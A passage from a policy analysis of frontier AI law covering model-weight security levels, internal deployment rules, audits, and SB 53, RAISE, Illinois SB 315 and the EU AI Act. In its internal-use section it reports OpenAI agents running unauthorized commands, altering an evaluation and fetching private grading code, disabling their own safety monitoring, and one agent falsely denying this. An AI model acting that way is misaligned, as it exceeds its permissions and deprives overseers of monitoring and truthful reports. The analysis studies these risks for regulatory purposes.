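| SL5 | The top-priority operations of the most capable states | A completely isolated network, eight independent layers |

Eight of the 38 attack methods were probably out of reach for the three weaker classes of attacker but feasible for states. A company well prepared for criminals may therefore have no defense against some methods that states use. It also cannot make up for a gap in one area by spending more in another. Better encryption, for example, does little good if an employee with access takes a bribe.

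The experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2, and disagreed somewhat over the details of SL3. They disagreed sharply about SL4 and SL5. Some thought the SL3 measures would stop any attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder the most capable states. A legislature could therefore require SL2 with broad expert support, but requiring SL4 would mean siding with some experts against others. RAND wrote in 2024 that SL5 was "currently not possible" and would probably require help from national security agencies.

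Developers do not publish their security level. In May 2025, Thiergart estimated that most frontier developers were just finishing SL2 and moving toward SL3, that a few might have started on SL4, and that some were much further behind. This was one person's impression, but a well-informed one, because Thiergart co-leads the SL5 Task Force, which works with the companies' security staff. If the estimate was right, most developers could not yet reliably stop a dishonest employee from stealing weights, because RAND's SL2 does not cover insiders, even though RAND calls them one of the biggest risks at that level.

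The task force wants frontier developers to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) is a first draft of what that would require. It is meant to protect against an attack comparable to 1,000 experts working for years with a budget of up to $1 billion. The draft concentrates on the work that takes longest, such as constructing secure buildings and getting chipmakers to add new protections. Nvidia's Blackwell chips, for example, depended on a separate processor to keep intruders out of their memory, and commercial chips were not designed to resist physical attack. Developers could not have complied with a law requiring SL5 in 2026, because they could not buy the necessary equipment.

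### How a slow connection protects a large file

The weights of a frontier model take up terabytes, far more than the text it writes. A developer can therefore slow theft by putting the weights behind a connection that is fast enough for text but too slow to copy all the weights out quickly.

A one-terabyte file contains 8 × 10^12 bits. At 1 gigabit per second, a thief could copy it out in about 2.2 hours, starting after the staff go home and finishing before midnight. At 10 megabits per second, the transfer would take about 9 days. After the first day, the thief would have only 11 percent of the file, and the security team would have had a day to notice.

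At roughly four bytes per token, the slower connection of 10 megabits per second can still carry about 300,000 tokens per second, enough to serve 6,000 users at once at 50 tokens per second each. That would suit a research laboratory, but a commercial service with a million simultaneous users would need 1.6 gigabits per second, and at that speed a thief could copy a terabyte in under an hour and a half. This conflict between serving users and slowing theft may help explain why RAND reported a "heated debate" among its experts. Some thought that limits on output were very useful and would hardly affect legitimate work, while others thought they were both ineffective and harmful.

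Thiergart and colleagues propose a limit on outgoing data as the last line of defense. They would build it into the hardware, so that it held even if an intruder had defeated every other measure unnoticed. The method works only if the weights are much larger than all the data that legitimately has to leave. Their draft therefore suggests keeping the model's intermediate reasoning inside the protected area and releasing only its final answers. Larger amounts of data would have to travel on encrypted drives, which might make it impractical to train one model across several distant data centers.

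A thief can also shrink the file by storing each weight in 4 bits instead of 16, which would cut the transfer time from nine days to a little over two, at some loss of quality. A network limit does not stop someone from carrying the weights out on a drive. It also does not stop distillation, in which a rival trains a new model to imitate the original's answers.

### What the laws require

None of the rules in the table below requires a particular RAND security level. They differ mainly in whether anyone other than the developer decides how much security is enough.

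| Rule | Strength of duty | Level of security required | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The 2023 order | Report | None | Rescinded January 2025 |
| California, SB 1047 | Meet a standard | Reasonable protection | Vetoed September 2024 |
| US export rule on AI diffusion | Meet a standard | Federal conditions for weights held abroad | Dropped May 2025 |
| New York, RAISE Act as first passed | Meet a standard | Reasonable protection | Replaced before it took effect |
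| California, SB 53 | Publish, then follow what was published | Whatever the developer chooses | In force |
| New York, RAISE Act as amended | As in SB 53 | As in SB 53 | Starts 1 January 2027 |
| Illinois, SB 315 | As in SB 53, with an outside audit | As in SB 53 | Main duties start 1 January 2028 |
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Meet a standard | Adequate protection | Enforceable since 2 August 2026 |

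SB 1047 would have required developers to put reasonable technical, physical and administrative protections in place before training began, and to take sophisticated attackers into account. It did not specify which measures to use, so a court might have had to decide after a theft whether a company had done enough. An analysis by the California Assembly lists outside audits, which would have allowed earlier checks, among the amendments proposed in committee.

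New York's legislature at first took a similar approach. The RAISE Act of June 2025 required reasonable cybersecurity protections. ARI's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025), a paper from an advocacy group, praised the act for giving the public recourse against careless companies. The cybersecurity duty was dropped in the amendment, which the governor signed on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. According to Pozza, Scott and White's *The RAISE Act* (2026), a developer's safety framework must now cover the security of unreleased weights, as in California.

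California's SB 53 requires large frontier developers to describe their "cybersecurity practices to secure unreleased model weights" against unauthorized changes or transfers by outsiders or their own staff. The natural reading of "unreleased" covers models that customers can use online but cannot download. A narrower reading, limited to models not yet on sale, would exclude weights that are just as dangerous if stolen.

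A developer must follow its own framework, so it breaks the law if it promises that two people will approve every copy of the weights and then lets one person approve a copy alone. But SB 53 sets no minimum for what a developer must promise. A developer can also weaken its framework later, as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. The Illinois audit should make such promises harder to ignore, but it does not require stronger ones.

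#### The European standard

Article 55 of the EU AI Act requires adequate cybersecurity for models with systemic risk and the physical infrastructure they run on. "Adequate" is about as vague as "reasonable", but the safety and security chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), drafted under Samwald, Bengio, Schaake and six vice-chairs, makes the requirement more specific for companies that sign the code.

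A signatory must set a "Security Goal" that names the attackers it intends to stop. These must include insiders, outsiders who do not work for a state, and any other attackers it expects given its models' current and near-future capabilities. The chapter doesn't name foreign states, but a company could hardly leave them out if they would obviously want its model.

The chapter then lists objectives, each with a measure for achieving it. For example, the company keeps a secure register of all the devices and places that hold the weights, so that it can account for every copy. Other measures include encryption, background checks, limits on output and barriers that stop a model from copying itself to outside systems. A signatory may replace most of these measures with others that achieve the same objective, but it must justify the change to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that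 supervises these models. The duty covers the whole life of the model, although companies may add protections in stages as the model becomes more capable.

The company sends the AI Office a report that states its security goal, lists its measures and explains how they meet the goal. The chapter names RAND's study as one of the benchmarks the company can use. The company needs outside security reviews only where its own expertise falls short, which leaves it some room to judge itself. Signing the code does not prove compliance with the act. Since August 2026, the Commission has been able to demand information, examine models and order recalls, as artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains.

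#### The export rule that lasted four months

The United States briefly had a binding federal rule on model weights. In January 2025, a week before Biden left office, the Department of Commerce issued its Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, which mainly controlled exports of advanced chips. The rule also required licenses to export the weights of the most powerful closed models, those trained with more than 10^26 operations, and set security conditions for storing them abroad. Models with published weights were exempt.

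The Trump administration announced on 13 May 2025 that it would rescind the rule, two days before companies had to start complying with most of it. Even in force, the rule would have addressed only part of the risk of theft, because export controls apply when technology leaves the country or reaches foreigners. A developer would not have needed a license to keep its weights in a poorly guarded data center in Texas.

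#### One theft under three laws

Suppose a foreign intelligence service steals the weights of a large developer's best model. The developer had described its defenses truthfully in its published framework and kept every promise it made there, but it had promised defenses only against criminals and dishonest employees and had not mentioned states.

If a foreign state stole a model's weights from a developer that had not planned for such an attacker, the developer would probably not have broken its security duty under SB 53. It would not even have to report the theft as a critical safety incident unless someone was killed or injured. Under SB 1047, California's lawyers could have argued that ignoring foreign states was unreasonable for such a valuable model. In the EU, the AI Office could ask why the developer's security goal left out an attacker it should have expected. Only the EU rule would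 also have let a regulator raise this before the theft, when the AI Office received the developer's report. The rule's effect will depend on how closely the AI Office reads those reports.

### Aging standards, published detail and open models

Attackers change their methods faster than legislatures change laws, so a fixed list of security measures could soon be out of date. It could also lead companies to spend money satisfying the list instead of fixing their real weaknesses. RAND acknowledged this danger and said that its own benchmarks were not a complete standard or a system for checking compliance. But it also warned that a company can follow every instruction in a very flexible framework and still be insecure.

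The EU's approach deals with much of this problem by keeping the objectives fixed and letting the measures change. ARI proposed that Congress let federal agencies set formal standards, based on the industry's best current practices, and hold companies to them. Agencies can revise a standard faster than a legislature can, but a new administration can also drop it without a vote in Congress, as happened with the export rule.

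A detailed public account of a company's defenses could also help attackers plan. SB 53 addresses this by letting developers redact details to protect their cybersecurity, as long as they keep the full text for five years and, where they can do so safely, describe what they removed and why. These redactions may leave the public with little more than a statement that the company takes security seriously. European signatories instead give the AI Office an unredacted copy, except where national security law requires redactions. Confidential reporting suits this subject better than publication, because a regulator needs the details and the public mostly needs to know that someone competent has checked them. A developer could still safely publish the class of attacker it prepares for, since that would reveal little about how to get past its defenses.

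Once anyone can download a model's weights, there is nothing left to steal, and RAND excluded openly released models from its study. The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* also exempts any closed model less capable than at least one model with public weights. This exemption is sensible, but it covers more closed models as open models improve. In *Our position on open-weights models* (July 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called open models without dangerous capabilities a public good.

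Guarding the weights of a model that can break into computers can delay the spread of that capability by several months, which gives people time to fix the flaws it could exploit. Critics could argue that this only delays the spread until open models catch up. In November, Amodei wrote that American frontier companies were rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. Thiergart argued that even if China caught up, its government and others would have strong reasons to sabotage American models, and that defenses against theft also help against sabotage.

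Securing the weights does not protect the techniques and design knowledge behind a model, to which a later study extended RAND's security levels. This knowledge is much harder to contain because it is spread across code, messages and people's heads. A rival with enough computing power could use a few stolen ideas to build a similar model without the weights, and the state laws on weight security do not cover such theft.

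### What developers promised in 2026

In 2024, RAND found that developers' safety policies often specified which attackers they meant to stop at each stage of a model's capability, but included no concrete plans for the security measures required. The SL5 draft of March 2026 supplies much of such a plan. Thiergart and colleagues thanked security leaders at Anthropic and OpenAI for contributing to the draft, but noted that these contributors do not necessarily endorse all of it. The task force wants developers to be able to reach SL5 within six months of deciding to do so, but leaves that decision to them.

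On 30 November, Amodei (2026) announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. It did so mainly to improve the security of its weights and the model's alignment, meaning how reliably it behaves as its developers intend. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes him as saying that Anthropic wanted "a higher standard of alignment and security than we had at that time". Amodei added that no incident had prompted the delay. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reported that the company had also moved more than 100 technical employees from work on more powerful models to other projects, including alignment.

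The delay is good evidence that a leading developer found its own protections insufficient for its next model and was willing to lose time to improve them. It is much weaker evidence of how secure the weights will be in January, since the announcement doesn't specify a class of attacker or a security level. Six weeks is enough to tighten access, fix software and remove stray copies of the weights, but far too short for the new buildings and chips that SL5 would require.

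Amodei also wanted the law to impose such delays. In *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, Ortutay (2026) reported his proposal to block the training or deployment of models that pass certain capability thresholds unless safety and security have improved to match. California's SB 53 contains no such condition, so Anthropic could have started training in November without breaking that law, unless its own published framework required it to wait.

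## Rules for models used inside the company

A developer's own staff usually start using a model long before release. OpenAI's staff had GPT-4 about six months before the public did, according to *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) by Apollo Research, an organization that tests AI models for deceptive behavior. During this period, a model can write the developer's code, run its experiments and have access to its systems, so it can do damage while it is still only used internally.

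The 2023 order covered unreleased models but set no rule for how the developer used them. The state laws set some rules for internal use, but these are weaker than the rules for release, and most of the information they produce stays confidential.

### How an unreleased model can do harm

Many AI developers' safety policies concentrate on tests before public release. Manufacturers test cars and toys before sale in the same way, because the main danger from those products is to the buyer. METR, a research group that evaluates frontier models, argued in *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025) that focusing on testing before release does not adequately manage the risks of AI, although much of METR's own earlier work had taken that approach.

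Internal models often have fewer safeguards and more power than the versions customers use. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) reports that companies often use "helpful-only" versions, which comply with any request, for research that refusals would hinder. Some employees can rewrite a model's standing instructions. The model may be able to read private code, change experimental code, start training runs and call on other models, none of which a customer's chatbot can do on the developer's servers.

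An employee could use an internal model for harm or give it a careless instruction. The model could also act against the company's wishes. If it works on the code that trains or monitors its successor, a flaw it introduces may end up in a product that millions of people use.

In its report, Apollo worried most about two outcomes. In one, a model with goals its developer never intended helps build later models, and progress becomes too fast for people to check. In the other, a company gains great power from its best models while outsiders don't know how capable those models are. Its five recommendations included writing a system card (a description of a model's abilities, tests and safeguards) before internal use begins and setting up a board to oversee that use.

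In April 2025 this was mostly an argument about the future, but evidence appeared the following year. In July 2026, the same month OpenAI agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face, five agents ran commands without permission on OpenAI's own research computers. They changed an evaluation's settings and retrieved private grading code, according to an OpenAI account quoted in Mowshowitz's *AI #195* (2026). In October, ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) reported two more cases of agents taking routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring. One of the agents then falsely denied doing so. OpenAI thought the behavior might be harmless over-persistence but said it had no satisfying explanation.

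A handful of cases is too few to estimate how often agents behave like this. But weakened monitoring is a serious failure even when nothing else goes wrong, because the company relies on monitoring to notice later problems.

Developers are also giving their models more of the research. Kwon and Casper quote Sam Altman's goals for OpenAI of having an automated "AI research intern" by September 2026 and a "true automated AI researcher" by March 2028. In September 2026, Anthropic estimated that its model Claude, under human supervision, had led 26 percent of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1 percent in February. Anthropic based the estimate on ratings by its own models.

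### What a rule must settle

Internal use of a model may have no clear start date, unlike its public release. A few engineers might try a half-finished model, then share it with colleagues, and some months later the whole company depends on it. A law could define the start of internal use as the first time anyone outside the training team uses the model, the point when it has done a set volume of work, or the day it gets a particular permission, such as being allowed to change training code. A test based on permissions would track the danger most closely, and a company could check it against its own access records.

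The law must then specify what assessment is required before a company uses a model internally. Tests on the public version of a model reveal little about a helpful-only version with access to the company's servers. A useful assessment would examine the model with the tools and permissions staff intend to give it.

Someone outside the company also has to receive the results. Once a product is on sale, customers, researchers and competitors soon report its faults. Kwon and Casper point out that internal use produces no such reports, so regulators know only what the company tells them. By contrast, American nuclear plants have government inspectors on site, and drug companies must submit their trial plans before testing begins. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) proposes that developers report a model's capabilities, how they use it, its safety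 measures and how they govern that use. The information about use is especially valuable, because a regulator can't learn from a list of capabilities whether the model is answering emails or rewriting the training code.

Internal models change constantly, which makes it harder to decide how often companies should report on them. Kwon and Casper describe a system that a company assesses in January and then alters every day in February, by training it further and connecting it to new tools. No single change looks important enough to require a new report, but by March the system may be far more capable than the one the company assessed. Fixed reporting dates reduce this problem only if each report describes the system as it is on that date.

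### What California requires

California's SB 53 defines "deploy" as making a frontier model available to a third party. A developer must publish a report on a model only when it deploys the model, so it could use one internally for years without publishing a report. Sharing the model with an outside organization mainly for development or evaluation does not count as deployment, but a limited release to a few customers does. The law leaves unclear whether a sister company counts as a third party, which could matter in a large conglomerate.

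In its safety framework, a large frontier developer must describe how it assesses and manages catastrophic risk from using its models internally, including the risk that a model gets around the company's oversight. It must also describe how it reviews its assessments and safeguards when deciding to deploy a model "or use it extensively internally". The Carnegie Endowment (2025), a think tank, takes this to mean that the company must explain, before such use, why it believes its measures are adequate. The developer must follow these parts of its framework, as it must the rest.

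SB 53 does not define "extensively". Kwon and Casper note that the word could refer to how long staff use the model, how much they use it, how closely they connect it to other systems or how far they rely on it. Each developer will probably choose its own meaning, and regulators should check whether a developer's framework defines the word.

A large frontier developer must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of "any assessment" of catastrophic risk from internal use. These are due every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that the developer sets and communicates in writing. The phrase "any assessment" raises a problem similar to the one Green-Lowe found in the 2023 order's testing rules. SB 53 is somewhat better, because a developer whose framework promises an assessment must carry it out. But the office receives only a summary, without the underlying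 test data, and Kwon and Casper found no mechanism in the law for independently checking the summary's accuracy.

The public sees even less. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), an analysis of the bill just before it passed, lists the changes lawmakers made to address opponents' concerns. Lawmakers removed internal risk assessments from the public disclosure requirements and substituted the confidential summaries. The final law exempts these summaries from public records requests and requires the office to restrict them to staff with a specific need to know. Each year from 2027, the state must publish anonymized information about critical safety incidents and reports from employees, but the law doesn't require it to publish such information about internal use.

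The legislature explained that the assessments might contain information that could "threaten public safety or compromise the response to an incident". That is a good reason to withhold a description of a weakness that an attacker could exploit, but a poor one for withholding whether a company is using a new model extensively or whether it assessed the model first.

Employees are therefore the state's best independent source of information. SB 53 protects those responsible for handling critical safety risks if they tell the attorney general about a serious danger. An engineer who works with an internal model every day but has no such responsibility must rely on California's general whistleblower law, which protects reports of legal violations.

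### New York's two definitions and the Illinois audit

New York first took a much stricter approach, under which large developers would have had to meet a standard. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), the original RAISE Act, defined "deploy" as using a frontier model or making it available to others, so its rules covered internal use as well as release. Before using a model internally, a large developer would have had to publish a safety protocol and put appropriate safeguards in place. It could not have used the model at all if doing so created an unreasonable risk of critical harm.

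The definition of deployment had exceptions for training, developing and evaluating a model. The exception for evaluation also covered work on "other frontier models", but the one for development mentioned only the model itself. On the natural reading, a company that used a finished model to help build the next one would have been deploying it. The safety protocol also had to describe tests of whether a model could help create another frontier model in a way that increased the risk of critical harm. No other American frontier law has addressed the use of AI to build AI as directly.

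None of this took effect. The amended act (New York State Senate, 2026) adopts California's definition of "deploy" and, like California's law, uses the word "extensively" without defining it. It improves on California's law in a few ways. A developer that wants to report less often than every three months needs the state's agreement. New York officials may share the summaries with other agencies, while California's law gives that permission only for incident reports and employees' reports. New York's new AI office may also add reporting or publication requirements by regulation, and could perhaps use this power to define "extensively".

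New York also requires a large developer to file a disclosure statement before it develops or operates a frontier model in the state, even if it never releases one. Kwon and Casper consider this a partial solution to a circular problem, in which regulators cannot question a company about its secret models if they don't know that the law covers the company. But the statement lists only owners, addresses and contacts, not the company's models. The amended act also lacks California's protections for whistleblowers.

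Illinois uses nearly the same definition of "deploy". It requires large developers to send summaries every three months or on another reasonable schedule that the state's emergency management agency agrees to, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. The version of the bill that the state Senate passed, published by the Illinois General Assembly, sets no later starting date for the summaries. The requirement therefore seems to begin on 1 January 2027, a year before Illinois requires a framework for assessing the risks.

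From 2028, the Illinois audit should provide the check that Kwon and Casper found missing in California and New York. In the Senate's version, the auditor examines compliance with the whole section of the law that covers the framework and the summaries, and may see all the material reasonably needed to do so. The auditor could discover that a developer had used a model extensively without the review it had promised in its framework.

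These laws leave out companies that only use models built by others, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) explains for New York. A bank that gives a rented model control of its internal systems, for example, has no duties under the frontier laws. The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a federal bill introduced in September 2025, would let the government demand a developer's code, training data and weights. But its ban on deploying a model without complying would apply only once the model leaves the developer's custody.

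### Whether the EU AI Act reaches unreleased models

The EU AI Act distinguishes between AI models and AI systems, which are the products that companies build from models. Under Article 2, the act applies to anyone who places a system on the market or puts it into service, which includes supplying it for one's own use. For general-purpose models, the same article lists only placing them on the market.

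*Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (2025), a memorandum from Apollo Research, treats whether the act covers internal models as an open question. The wording of Article 2 suggests that it does not, as does Recital 97, a non-binding introductory passage that guides courts in interpreting the act. The recital states that the duties for models begin once they reach the market, and it excludes models that a developer uses before then solely for research, development and prototyping.

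But Recital 97 also supports the opposite view. Under the recital, a provider's own model counts as being on the market if the provider builds it into a system and puts that system into service. Staff rarely use a bare model, since they need to connect it to files, tools and other software, so Kwon and Casper conclude that most internal models in practical use would be covered. The recital exempts models used for purely internal processes that are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights, but models with systemic risk should always be subject to the relevant obligations.

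The act's research exemptions probably do not change the result. One applies to systems that exist solely for scientific research, and Kwon and Casper argue that developing a commercial model does not qualify. Another covers research and testing before a model or system reaches the market or enters service. Apollo Research reads this exemption as ending once the model or system is deployed, even internally.

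The argument that the EU AI Act covers internal use looks stronger for a model with systemic risk that does much of its developer's commercial research, because Recital 97 nearly describes this situation. But a recital cannot override the wording of an article, and a court might decide that Article 2 is clear. Even a ruling that the Act covers such use might achieve little. The Act would probably apply only to use within the EU, so an American company could keep its unreleased model out of its European offices.

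What the AI Office would receive is also uncertain. Kwon and Casper expect it to see only the company's general safety framework and any reports of serious incidents, because the Code of Practice requires a detailed report on a model only when the company places it on the market. This seems hard to reconcile with their reading of Recital 97, because if internal use counts as placing a model on the market, the detailed report should also be due when internal use begins.

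### Six months of internal use under each law

Suppose a large frontier developer with offices in California, New York, Illinois and Paris finishes training a model and gives it to all its research staff on 1 May 2028. It releases the model 184 days later, on 1 November. The company has signed the EU code and sends its state summaries at the end of each calendar quarter. The table assumes that Congress has not overridden the state laws.

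| Rule | By 1 May, when internal use starts | From 1 May to 31 October | By 1 November, the day of release |
|---|---|---|---|
| The 2023 order, had it lasted | Reports on training, security and any red-teaming | Further reports to the government | No separate duty |
| California, SB 53 | Review of risks and safeguards, as the framework describes | Confidential summaries on 30 June and 30 September | Public report on the model |
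| New York, RAISE Act as first passed | Published protocol, safeguards in place, no unreasonable risk | The same duties continue | The same standard applies to release |
| New York, RAISE Act as amended | As in California, plus a disclosure statement | As in California | As in California |
| Illinois, SB 315 | As in New York's amended act | As in California, with an annual audit | As in California |
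| EU, if internal use counts as placing on the market | Model report to the AI Office | Updates after material changes | Update if needed |
| EU, if it does not | Risk assessment during development | Risk assessment continues | Model report to the AI Office |

California would receive its first summary 60 days after internal use began, and the public would get a report on the model after 184 days. If the developer instead chose to send its summaries at the end of March and September, California would receive the first one after 152 days, if a six-month schedule counted as reasonable. New York and Illinois could refuse that schedule.

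A slower internal rollout would weaken the state rules further. If only 20 engineers used the model until August, the developer could argue that extensive use began then and postpone its review by three months. New York's original law did not depend on whether use was extensive, and it is the only American law in the table that would have required a public document and a set level of safety from the first day of internal use.

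### Secrecy, slower research and a waiting period

Companies have a legitimate interest in keeping unreleased models secret. Competitors could learn which methods work from a detailed account of a model's capabilities, and thieves could learn what to steal. Confidential reporting addresses most of this concern, as it does for the security of model weights. A brief public notice, delayed by a few months, could still state when extensive internal use began and whether the model had been assessed beforehand, while revealing little of value to competitors.

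The objection that rules on internal use slow research is harder to answer. Developers have to use a model to find its faults, and the same work may both test the model and improve the company's code. Kwon and Casper accept that this makes development hard to separate from use. A law that required a full assessment before anyone tried a model would delay safety research as well as other work. New York's original exceptions for development and evaluation would have avoided that delay, but companies and regulators would then have argued over where development ends.

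The difficulty grows as models take over more of the research. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a report on implementing California's SB 53, says the state will need to respond to "recursive self-improvement", in which AI fully automates AI research and might then advance extremely fast. SB 53 sets no minimum delay before a developer can use a new model internally, so the developer may put it to work on the next model as soon as its own framework allows.

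In November 2026, Dario Amodei proposed in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that developers be required to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. The proposal was part of a wider plan for federal legislation. As an experiment, Anthropic will wait 14 days before it uses each new frontier model for research on making AI more capable.

In the example above, a 60-day wait would end on 30 June, the day the first summaries reached the states, and a 90-day wait would end on 30 July. Regulators would then have some information before the model was used to develop its successor, which the present schedule does not guarantee. The wait would take up a third to half of the six months before release. Researchers could still use older models during the wait, so it would slow research less than those fractions suggest. But the proposal covers only much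 stronger models, which are the ones a company would most want to use.

A federal law would delay all American developers equally, so none would lose ground to a domestic rival, but it would not bind foreign developers. If the American lead over Chinese models is six months, the low end of Amodei's range, a 90-day wait that stopped all progress would use up half of it. The actual loss would be smaller because research would continue during the wait, but it would recur with each much stronger model.

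The proposal also needs a definition of "much stronger" that developers cannot interpret as loosely as "extensively". Otherwise, a company could divide a large advance into several small ones and never have to wait. Since outsiders cannot see which model is writing a company's training code, enforcement would depend on access records that an auditor or inspector could examine.

A waiting period reduces risk only if someone uses the time to test the model and can extend the delay if the results are bad. Based on OpenAI's cases, testers could, for example, give agents realistic permissions on an isolated copy of the company's systems, check whether the agents interfere with the monitoring, and then ask them what they did.

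## Compulsory testing, outside audits and the power to stop a release

The 2023 order asked for test results but required no tests, set no minimum safeguards and stated no consequence for a model that did badly in testing. In the DC Journal, Green-Lowe called NIST an excellent choice to write the testing guidance, because its cybersecurity standards already helped protect federal agencies. But the guidance could improve safety only if companies ran the tests.

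A law can go further by making developers test their models, publish the results, let outsiders check the work, or obey an order not to release a model. A law can impose any of these duties without the others, so a developer might test thoroughly but keep the results secret, or publish results that nobody outside the company can verify. Only a power to stop a release lets a government act on a bad result before people start using the model.

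| Rule | Must the developer test? | Must it publish results? | Do outsiders check? | Can the government stop a release? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The 2023 order | No | No, only report them confidentially | No | No |
| California, SB 53 | Only as its own framework promises | Summaries at release | Only as its own framework promises | No |
| New York, RAISE Act as amended | As in California | As in California | As in California | No |
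| Illinois, SB 315 | As in California, from 2028 | Summaries at release, and a redacted audit report | Yearly audit of compliance, from 2028 | No |
| EU AI Act | Yes | Mostly no, but the AI Office receives them | The AI Office can examine the model | Yes |
| Executive Order 14409 | No | No | Government testing, if the developer agrees | No |

South Korea's duty to assess and reduce risks also means some testing in practice.

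### Tests that the developer chooses

California's SB 53 and the other state laws concentrate on catastrophic risk, which they define as a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident of a kind listed in the law. A large developer's framework must describe how the developer decides whether a model's abilities could pose such a risk, and how it uses outside evaluators. When the developer releases a new model, it must publish summaries of its assessments and their results, and say how far outside evaluators were involved.

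SB 53 lets developers choose their own tests. To find out whether a model could help a novice make a biological weapon, one developer might spend two months watching volunteers plan laboratory work with and without the model's help, while another might spend an afternoon giving the model 100 multiple-choice questions. Either could comply, as long as its framework described the method it used. A developer could also comply without using an outside evaluator, as long as it truthfully stated that none took part.

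The law is stricter about honesty. No frontier developer, large or small, may make a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk from its models or how it manages that risk. Large developers also may not mislead people about whether they follow their frameworks. Davis Wright Tremaine notes that New York and Illinois have similar rules, with an exception for good-faith statements. Under the Illinois text, such a statement must also have been reasonable in the circumstances. The rule probably covers a chief executive's interviews and social media posts too, because it is not limited to official documents.

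If a model did well on a test of its ability to break into power companies, and its developer announced that testing had found no serious cyber risk, the developer would probably be breaking the law. If the developer had never run the test and said that it hadn't, its statement would be true. The rule against false statements makes published results more reliable, but it gives a company worried about what it might find a reason to test less. The attorney general also can't sue over a false statement until someone finds out what happened inside the company.

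The Carnegie Endowment's *Trust but Verify* (November 2026) defends this kind of law as a way to gather evidence. Singer and colleagues write that lawmakers who act early may lock in rules that don't work, while those who wait may leave people exposed to serious harm. SB 53 lets companies design their own precautions and disclose the evidence behind them, while the government checks their claims. The study calls the law a critical first step that should not be the last. It says California must strengthen its "evaluation and assessment ecosystem" and lists the level of detail in safety frameworks among the early choices that will shape the law for years.

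So far, California has relied much more on trusting developers than on verifying what they say. Its officials can sue over a false statement, but the state does not test the models itself. The study also reports that risks that were hypothetical a year earlier are now documented, including models that exploited unknown software flaws and got into outside databases. These findings make the evidence from SB 53 more valuable, but they also weaken the case for waiting much longer to set minimum standards.

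Expertise may be as scarce as legal authority. By the time the Carnegie study appeared, one of its writers had moved to the California office that administers SB 53, another had joined Anthropic, and a member of its advisory group had joined OpenAI. A state that wants to check developers' claims has to hire from the same small group of people that developers recruit from.

### What the Illinois auditor checks

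Illinois is the first state to require independent audits of frontier developers, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026). MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* reports that supporters of the California and New York laws also wanted audits, but neither final law included them.

The developer chooses and pays its own auditor. Under the version of SB 315 that the Illinois Senate passed, neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee may not depend on the audit's result. The auditor must have shown that it is competent, including by having employed or hired people with technical expertise in frontier model safety. These conditions rule out the most obvious conflicts of interest, but an auditor that hopes to be hired again next year still has a reason to be lenient, as financial auditors do.

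A large developer must hire an auditor every year, starting on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after it first counts as large, whichever is later. The auditor may read unredacted versions of whatever the developer has published. To protect secrets, the developer can make the auditor read documents on its premises and can restrict note-taking.

The auditor decides whether the developer has "substantially complied" with the section of the law on frameworks, release reports, summaries of internal use and false statements. In the report, the auditor must explain any material departures, recommend ways to improve compliance and assess the developer's internal controls, including whether the senior staff responsible have enough authority. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy within 30 days of receiving the report. State officials may ask to see the report, but the developer can redact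 their copy too.

The Senate's text sets no deadline for the auditor to finish, so the first reports might not appear until late 2028 or 2029. A company that releases a new model every three months would release four between annual audits. The audit can uncover a pattern of broken promises and give the attorney general evidence for a lawsuit, but it comes too late to keep a particular model off the market.

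MultiState points out that the delay until 2028 gives about a year and a half to build the auditing expertise the law will need. The delay is probably necessary, because requiring audits before there are competent auditors would mostly produce paperwork.

### How a company can pass by promising little

Alder and Birch are two hypothetical large developers. In its framework, Alder promises 12 tests for dangerous abilities on every model, three weeks of red-teaming by outsiders, and no release until two independent experts agree that the safeguards work. Birch's framework covers all ten topics on the state's list, but in it Birch promises only that a senior employee will consider "relevant evidence" about each risk before release.

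In a busy summer, Alder runs 11 of its 12 tests and ends the red-teaming after 16 days. Birch's senior employee spends an afternoon reading the results of two short tests and approves the release. The auditor may well have to report material departures at Alder, which could then be penalized for breaking its own framework. The auditor finds that Birch did everything it said it would, so Birch gets the better report, even though its model has had far less testing and could be much more dangerous. Because Alder is worse off for having promised more, its lawyers will probably advise it to promise less next year.

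The Illinois law offers some protection against a framework like Birch's. The framework must describe thresholds for dangerous abilities and how the company applies safeguards, and a description with too little content might not meet that requirement. Journalists and customers can also compare the two frameworks. But the auditor's recommendations concern how well the company complies, and the Senate's text has no provision for assessing whether the company's promises were good enough.

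A developer can also change its promises just before a release. Suppose Alder's new model crosses a danger threshold in its framework on 1 June. Alder could raise the threshold on 2 June, release the model on 3 June, and publish the new framework with its reasons for the change by 2 July. Alder would have to summarize its risk assessment on the day of release and could not mislead anyone about its compliance, but neither duty would stop the release.

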